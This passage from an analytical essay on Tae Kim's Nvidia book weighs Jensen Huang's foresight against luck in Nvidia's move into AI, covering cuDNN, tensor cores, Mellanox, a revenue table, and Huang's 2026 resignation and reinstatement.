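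Witt's version seems more likely to be complete, because Catanzaro was a vice president at Nvidia when he gave his account and had little reason to bring up an old quarrel with colleagues. It also changes Kim's story in the podcast, where Huang sees the AlexNet result, decides that AI will be huge and assigns many employees to it from about 2013. If Witt is right, a researcher two years out of graduate school made the proposal, and Huang overruled the people who had turned it down. That fits Kim's picture of a company where a good idea could reach the top quickly.

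Kim's book gives one reason Huang could move people so fast. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *The Nvidia Way Quotes*, the sales chief Jay Puri says that managers at Nvidia do not gain power by having large teams, so they don't hold on to staff whom the company needs elsewhere. Still, the change was gradual. Nvidia released cuDNN in 2014. Catanzaro left for the Chinese internet company Baidu and came back in 2016 to run a new laboratory for applied deep learning. He was its only member at first, but three years later it had 40 researchers.

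cuDNN brought in no money directly, since Nvidia gave it away. It made Nvidia's cards the easiest ones to use for deep learning, and the company earned its return when people bought more of them.

### DGX-1, tensor cores and Mellanox

In April 2016, Nvidia announced the DGX-1, a complete $129,000 computer for deep learning with eight of its data-center GPUs and the software already installed. Huang delivered the first one to OpenAI himself that August. Kim credits him with seeing early that Nvidia should sell whole AI servers, and names no one who opposed the idea. The DGX-1 was a small business at first, but it showed that Nvidia could charge for a system as well as for chips. The GB200 rack that Kim describes has 72 GPUs and costs $2 million to $3 million, which is roughly $28,000 or more per GPU, compared with about $16,000 for the DGX-1.

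Tensor cores, which arrived with the Volta chip in 2017, were Nvidia's first large change to its GPUs specifically for neural networks. Dally explains that the 2012 chips were good at arithmetic with 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, which graphics and scientific simulation need. Training a neural network works well with 16-bit numbers, which take up less memory and need smaller circuits. A tensor core multiplies two 4-by-4 tables of such numbers and adds the result to a third table, doing 64 multiplications in one step. The AlexNet layer above would need about 33.6 million of these steps. With its 640 tensor cores, Volta could finish the layer in a theoretical minimum of about 35 microseconds, roughly 80 times faster than a GTX 580.

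Google had by then built its own chip for neural networks, the TPU, which did little except multiply matrices. Dally concedes that such a chip is somewhat cheaper to make. Nvidia considered a similar design for data centers but chose to add tensor cores to a programmable GPU, so that researchers could still run kinds of layers that nobody had planned for. Dally says Nvidia weighed all the options before deciding, but he does not say who argued for which. Buyers paid for tensor cores as part of the chip, so Nvidia's accounts show no separate return on them.

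In March 2019, Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox, an Israeli networking company and the leading maker of InfiniBand equipment, for about $7 billion. Kim told Hickey that Huang wanted Mellanox because AI work would one day spread across tens of thousands of servers, and that the press release proves this. The release did describe future data centers as giant machines with tens of thousands of computers, but it cited data science as well as AI. Nvidia already knew about the problem of spreading AI work across servers, since Catanzaro and his co-authors had run into it with 16 servers in 2013. Kim mentions no opposition inside the company. Approval by Chinese regulators took the longest, and the purchase did not close until April 2020.

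In Sequoia Capital's *Nvidia CTO Michael Kagan*, Kagan, a Mellanox founder who became Nvidia's chief technology officer, says Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox helped turn it from a chip company into a designer of whole AI data centers. He has an obvious interest in that view, but later sales support it. Nvidia's networking revenue grew 162 percent in a year, according to TBPN Digest's *Tae Kim on Nvidia's culture, the TPU threat, and why Blackwell demand* (2025).

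### How long the money took

Nvidia's annual filings give revenue by market. The fiscal year to January 2014 is mostly 2013.

| Fiscal year, ending in January | Data center | Gaming | Data center's share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.2 billion | $1.5 billion | 5% |
| 2017 | $0.8 billion | $4.1 billion | 12% |
| 2021 | $6.7 billion | $7.8 billion | 40% |
| 2026 | $193.7 billion | $16.0 billion | 90% |

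The data-center figures include scientific supercomputers and other work, so AI's share in the early years was even smaller. In the three years after Huang made AI the priority, gaming added about $2.5 billion to Nvidia's annual revenue and data centers added about $0.6 billion. Gamers were still funding the company's plans, as they had with CUDA. Interest in deep learning was growing much faster than sales. Huang wrote in 2016 that Nvidia was working with more than 3,400 companies on deep learning, up nearly 35-fold in two years, so it had started with about 100.

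Data-center revenue first passed gaming revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2020. That was Nvidia's first full quarter owning Mellanox, which had sold $1.3 billion of equipment in 2019, so part of the increase came from the acquisition. Data-center revenue did not pass gaming for a full fiscal year until the one that ended in January 2023, a decade after Catanzaro showed his prototype to the software team. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months before that fiscal year ended, too late to account for much of the year's data-center revenue.

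The largest increase came in spring 2023, when Nvidia forecast quarterly sales about $4 billion above what Wall Street expected. Kim recalls that the company's value rose by about $170 billion in a day. He told Hickey that CUDA took "five or 10 years" to take off, but on What's Your Problem? he said it took off in 2022, sixteen years after its launch. The shorter estimate is about right for researchers, who had adopted CUDA by 2012, but the later date is closer for revenue.

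## Foresight or luck: Kim's explanation and other histories

Kim attributes Nvidia's rise mostly to Huang. In his account, Huang looks five to fifteen years ahead, and he kept CUDA on every chip despite investors' complaints about the cost, partly because he had absorbed a theory of how successful companies fail. The publisher goes further in its description of the book, crediting Nvidia with seeing the AI wave before anyone else.

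This explanation combines several claims about Huang. He may have foreseen that many people would want a parallel chip, or more specifically that neural networks would become its main use. He may have persisted with CUDA without proof that enough people would pay for it, or he may simply have moved fast once they did. The strength of the evidence varies widely among these claims.

### The innovator's dilemma

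The theory comes from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard professor who published *The Innovator's Dilemma* in 1997. His main example was the disk drive. Around 1980, the leading makers of 8-inch drives sold them to minicomputer companies, which wanted more storage every year. A new 5.25-inch drive held less and cost more per megabyte, so those customers had no use for it, but desktop PC makers wanted it because it was small. The small drives then improved until minicomputer companies could use them too, and by that time newcomers dominated the business. The dilemma is that the established firms lost their lead by doing what managers are supposed to do, which is to listen to their best customers and invest where profits are highest.

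Huang took this as "gospel" and hired Christensen as an adviser for a while, according to the Claremont Review of Books, which reviewed Kim's book together with Stephen Witt's *The Thinking Machine* (2025). The review gives the example of Honda, which sold small motorcycles to teenagers before it took on the carmakers. Huang saw Nvidia as Honda and Intel as the incumbent, too busy selling business computers to worry about graphics cards for teenagers.

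CUDA fits the theory quite well. The GeForce 8800 made a poor supercomputer, since it could calculate only with 32-bit numbers and its memory could not correct errors. But the best card cost $599, and a laboratory with no supercomputer could tolerate the faults until later chips fixed them. Huang departed from Christensen's advice in one way, by building CUDA into his main product. Christensen wanted companies to put a product like CUDA in a small separate unit, where small orders would count as success.

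The theory cannot tell a company which new market to enter. Christensen thought that nobody could forecast a market that did not yet exist, and advised firms to plan for learning instead. Claremont Review of Books interprets CUDA similarly, as a "talent search" in which Huang gave tools to many scientists in the hope that one of them would make a breakthrough that depended on Nvidia's chips.

Some invented numbers show why this could be a sensible bet. Suppose each of twenty scientific fields has an independent 5 percent chance of becoming a huge market for parallel chips. A company that picks one field has a 5 percent chance of success. A company that serves all twenty has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will become a huge market, and it doesn't need to know which. But if this was Huang's plan, it counts against the publisher's claim, because someone who had already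 seen the AI wave would have had little reason to search so widely.

### Who foresaw what

There is good evidence that Nvidia had foresight about parallel computing. It was hiring for it by 2004 and named uses outside graphics on the day it announced CUDA. It's harder to say how much of that foresight was Huang's. Claremont Review of Books credits David Kirk, whom Huang had hired, with the idea of basing Nvidia's graphics cards on parallel computing. Buck's group at Stanford, AMD and at least one industry analyst had similar expectations about GPUs by 2006, and Intel soon put a lot of money into Larrabee.

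The expectation was also old. Thinking Machines, a Massachusetts company, built supercomputers with as many as 65,536 simple processors in the 1980s and went bankrupt in 1994. According to *Book review*, most experts still thought parallel software was too hard to write when Nvidia increased its spending on it. Huang deserves some credit for disagreeing, but Thinking Machines had disagreed too, without Nvidia's revenue from gamers to support it while it waited.

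The evidence that Nvidia foresaw deep learning is thin. The company left neural networks off its lists of uses and did not always answer Hinton's emails. PC Gamer's *Intel CEO laments Nvidia's 'extraordinarily lucky' AI dominance* reports that Pat Gelsinger, then running Intel, said Huang had worked very hard on parallel chips for graphics "and then got extraordinarily lucky". Gelsinger also said Nvidia "didn't even want to support their first AI project". He is hardly neutral, since he had worked on Larrabee and believes Intel's history would have been very different if it had not canceled the project after he left.

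Bryan Catanzaro, who had worked on Larrabee software, replied that Nvidia's success came from "vision and execution", which Intel lacked. TweakTown's *Intel CEO on NVIDIA AI GPU dominance* quotes him as saying that he went to Nvidia in 2008 to work on machine learning. Together with Buck's early research, this is the best evidence that some people at Nvidia took the subject seriously before AlexNet, but it is limited. Catanzaro was still a doctoral student at Berkeley in 2008, and his machine-learning paper of that year was about support vector machines, a rival method to neural networks. And if Nvidia had had a clear vision of deep learning, its software team would probably not have turned down cuDNN in 2013.

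Huang seems to claim less than Kim's publisher does. *Book review* reports that in Witt's book, Huang attributes Nvidia's success to "luck, founded by vision". TweakTown's *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang 'got lucky'* reports that Gelsinger remembers Huang saying in a debate that he "got really lucky with AI workload" because it demanded the kind of chip Nvidia made. That is a competitor's memory of a conversation, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with what Huang told Witt.

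### Persistence, Starboard and the phone chips

Witt describes the CUDA years more starkly than Kim does. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2025), *'The rocket ship keeps going off'*, he says Nvidia built its technology "without any users, without any customers" and that its share price fell or stagnated for ten years. The first claim is an exaggeration, because CUDA had early users in oil exploration and medicine. But Nvidia did not have a market big enough to justify the expense, and in that sense Huang did persist without proof.

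The pressure to stop is easiest to see in 2013, when Starboard Value, an activist hedge fund that buys into companies and pushes them to change, bought 4.4 million Nvidia shares for about $62 million. In his excerpt on the episode, Kim explains why Nvidia looked cheap. The market valued the company at $8 billion, including $3 billion in cash, and its shares traded at 14 times annual earnings, or less than nine times without the cash. Investors were paying very little for Nvidia's future, so they can't have thought CUDA was worth much.

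One executive told Kim that the board was very worried Starboard would force cuts to CUDA. Another compared the tension to "DEFCON 3", the middle level of the US military's alert scale. Nothing in the excerpt indicates that Starboard asked for such cuts. Its chief executive, Jeff Smith, remembers pushing mainly for share buybacks and for less work on products other than GPUs, such as phone processors. Nvidia announced a $1 billion buyback in November 2013 and authorized another $1 billion. The shares rose about 20 percent over the next few months, and Starboard had sold all its shares by March 2014.

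The Claremont Review of Books tells a much more dramatic story, in which directors nearly staged a coup over CUDA and Huang had to fight off a hostile takeover. If the reviewer means the Starboard episode, "takeover" is the wrong word, because Starboard owned less than 1 percent of Nvidia. Smith now says "we never should have exited the position". After two stock splits, his 4.4 million shares would have become 176 million, worth about $28 billion at the $160 price Kim quoted on November 12, 2026.

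But Starboard was right about the phone chips. Nvidia had spent years trying to sell its Tegra processors to phone makers and paid $367 million in 2011 for Icera, a British company that designed modem chips. Qualcomm could offer phone makers a processor and a modem together, and Nvidia never caught up. The company began closing the Icera business in 2015 and found other buyers for Tegra, including carmakers and Nintendo.

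This failure is awkward for Kim's thesis because the phone effort had the same chief executive and culture as CUDA in the same years, and Huang persisted with it too. Persistence alone therefore can't explain why CUDA succeeded. Kim could reasonably answer that Huang's skill lay in knowing which project to drop. In phones Nvidia was losing to a strong leader, while no rival had anything as good as CUDA and the number of CUDA developers kept growing. Huang could see all of this at the time. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, makes a related point in Nolan and Kahn (2026), *The downfall of Jensen Huang, AI's $5.7 trillion man*. He thinks Huang made Nvidia exceptional by being willing to make big bets and to keep going when some of them failed.

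Huang's oldest failure dates from 1993, when he correctly predicted that PC owners would want 3D graphics but chose the wrong way to draw them. Microsoft's DirectX, the software standard that won, was incompatible with Nvidia's chips. Huang told the podcast Acquired that Nvidia's approach was "completely the wrong answer". With CUDA, his greatest success, he was again right about the broad direction, and the design was general enough that he didn't need to get the details right as well.

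### How fast Nvidia reacted

Kim's case is strongest for the period after AlexNet. Catanzaro took cuDNN to Huang in 2013, and Nvidia released it the following year. *Book review* estimates that Huang's decision to make AI the top priority was worth a trillion dollars. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning is sound, since AMD also sold powerful GPUs and made no comparable move. Huang also made the decision at about the time Starboard was buying Nvidia's shares, when a nervous chief executive might have avoided another expensive project with no revenue. But he was quick only by the standards of large companies, since researchers had been publishing results on neural networks and GPUs for years.

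Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox shows both speed and luck. Kim presented it as foresight in the Numlock interview. He is more candid in his book, where he calls Mellanox "a happy accident for Nvidia in some respects" and cites an executive who says Huang was not thinking of buying the company when it came up for sale.

Mellanox came up for sale because of Starboard, a fund that bought 11 percent of the company in January 2017, attacked its management for poor results, and in June 2018 won the right to approve three new directors. An outside company offered $102 a share that September, and Huang joined the bidding in October. Intel and the chip maker Xilinx stopped at around $122.50. Nvidia won with $125, a margin of 2 percent, or roughly $140 million on a $6.9 billion purchase. By spring 2024 the former Mellanox business was bringing in $3.2 billion a quarter.

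Kim calls the Mellanox purchase a typical Nvidia achievement because "the company pounced when others didn't". By his own account, two others did, including Intel. If Intel had bid a few dollars more, Nvidia might have had to buy its networking equipment from its oldest rival. After the deal, Huang told analysts that AI would need thousands of connected servers. He was right, and well ahead of most people, but he worked out the value of Mellanox after a hedge fund had put it on the market.

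### The case for luck in other histories

Almost everything decisive between CUDA's release and AlexNet happened outside Nvidia. Hinton's students chose the problem and wrote the code. Gamers paid for the chips, AMD was losing billions, and Intel gave up on Larrabee as a graphics card three years before AlexNet. If enough of this had gone differently, Huang might have held the same convictions and ended up running a graphics company with an expensive side project, and nobody would have asked Kim to write a book about it.

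The arithmetic of the twenty fields also applies to companies. If ten chief executives each make a bold bet with a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them wins, and afterwards the winner seems to have foreseen the outcome. A history of the winner can't show whether the cause was foresight or luck, however many interviews it contains.

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, gives the coincidences a larger role than Kim does in his essay *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (2024). His three main figures are Hinton, who kept working on neural networks when they were out of fashion; Huang; and Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created ImageNet. Each of them ignored sensible advice. Without Li's labeled photographs, which Nvidia had no part in assembling, Krizhevsky would have had a fast way to train a large network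 but far too little data to train it on. Lee admires Huang's stubbornness, but in his account it succeeded because Hinton and Li were also stubborn and were working on the other parts that deep learning needed.

The heroes of *Genius Makers* (2021), by Cade Metz of the New York Times, are the researchers and the companies that competed for them. It opens with an auction in December 2012, when Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever sold their tiny company. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and the London laboratory DeepMind bid for it, and Google won at $44 million. Nvidia's absence proves little about Huang's foresight, since a chip supplier had less reason to buy a research team. But these four companies were prepared to pay for deep learning before Catanzaro had shown his prototype to Nvidia's software team, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Nvidia saw its potential first.

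In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential methods by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to them, and the field waited decades until chips that Nvidia had designed for games happened to fit. Hooker credits this to luck rather than to anyone's foresight. Her argument explains the long delay better than Kim's does, but it is less good at explaining why the winning chips were Nvidia's and not AMD's, which still has to be explained by CUDA and Huang's persistence.

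Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) is a history of the whole semiconductor industry that focuses on governments and manufacturers, above all TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. In the few pages he gives Nvidia, Miller credits Huang with spending heavily on CUDA and discovering a new market for parallel processing, but writes that Huang could see the potential of AI only dimly at the time. This account is closer to the documents than the publisher's claim is. Miller later endorsed Kim's book, but even in his praise on the publisher's page, he calls Nvidia's ascent "unexpected".

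Witt's account is the closest to Kim's, since Huang is the main actor in both. Witt calls Huang "a singular individual" in the interview with Lichtenberg, but he also gives Catanzaro's appeal over cuDNN a central place. In *Jensen Huang, from hero to zero*, Cellan-Jones (2026) describes Witt's book as a story of bold moves into markets that did not exist yet, which investors kept undervaluing. Witt differs from Kim mostly in tone. The Claremont Review of Books finds Kim clearer on how Huang runs the company, and Witt better on how close to miraculous the bet's success was. Kim sees a method that other managers could copy, but if Witt is right about the odds, a manager who copied it would usually lose the money.

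The reviewer concludes that there would be no AI without Nvidia, a stronger claim than either the evidence or Lee's account supports. Microsoft researchers had trained a convolutional network on a GPU before CUDA was available, and AMD's chips could do the same arithmetic. Without CUDA, deep learning would probably still have arrived on graphics cards, whether from Nvidia or another company, but later and with more difficulty.

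### Huang's resignation and return

After Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, people began to cite Kim's book as saying that Nvidia would be lost without Huang. Kim replied the same day that his views "have evolved in the years since I wrote those passages". He now believed that Nvidia had enough talent to thrive under a new chief executive, provided it was Rene Haas, the head of the chip designer Arm, or Ian Buck. He also thought it critical to keep Jonah Alben, who leads GPU engineering.

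Kim's position changed, but less than it seems. He had always said that culture made Nvidia, and a culture that collapses when Huang leaves is hard to distinguish from Huang himself. The new position therefore fits his thesis better than the old one did. But he still allowed only two possible successors, which suggests that he thinks as much as ever about individual leaders. The post was also partly investment advice, since he called the shares "extremely undervalued" in it. A company with sold-out products needs a different kind of leader from one with an unpopular idea, so Kim could be right about 2026 and also right that CUDA needed Huang in 2006.

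In *Jensen Didn't Create the AI Boom. It Created Him*, Lessin disputed the view of investors and reporters that the resignation meant the end of the boom. Her title is right about Huang's fame and power. In early 2013, after twenty years in charge, he was running an $8 billion company with a flat share price, and the boom later raised its value to as much as $5.7 trillion. The title is less convincing as a history of the technology, because Huang had funded the software that AlexNet ran on years before the boom began.

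The board reinstated Huang on November 23, days after rejecting his offer to return. *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, stock jumps 30% premarket* (2026) reports that the shares rose 31 percent before the market opened, and that the Nasdaq 100 index gained 7.2 percent. Nvidia would have had to make up 23 percent of the index to produce that gain by itself, which is probably well above its real share, so investors apparently thought his return was good for other technology companies too. Reuters' *Jensen Huang's Comeback to Nvidia Underscores His Outsized Grip on AI* (2026) took the comeback as a sign of his influence over markets and in Washington.

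The jump doesn't show how the market judged the whole story, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect. Nvidia had the same CUDA, developers and customers on November 22 as it did a day later. The outlook for the next few years had changed, and Huang's presence was only part of that. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that Nvidia said it had received assurances from senior US officials that his return posed no national security risk, and that President Trump took credit for the decision. Investors may have been paying for better relations with the government, or for an end to the uncertainty, as well as for Huang's judgment.

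Kim also can't easily use the share price as evidence, because his argument depends on investors having misjudged Huang for years. They valued CUDA at close to nothing in the same year that Catanzaro brought cuDNN to Huang.
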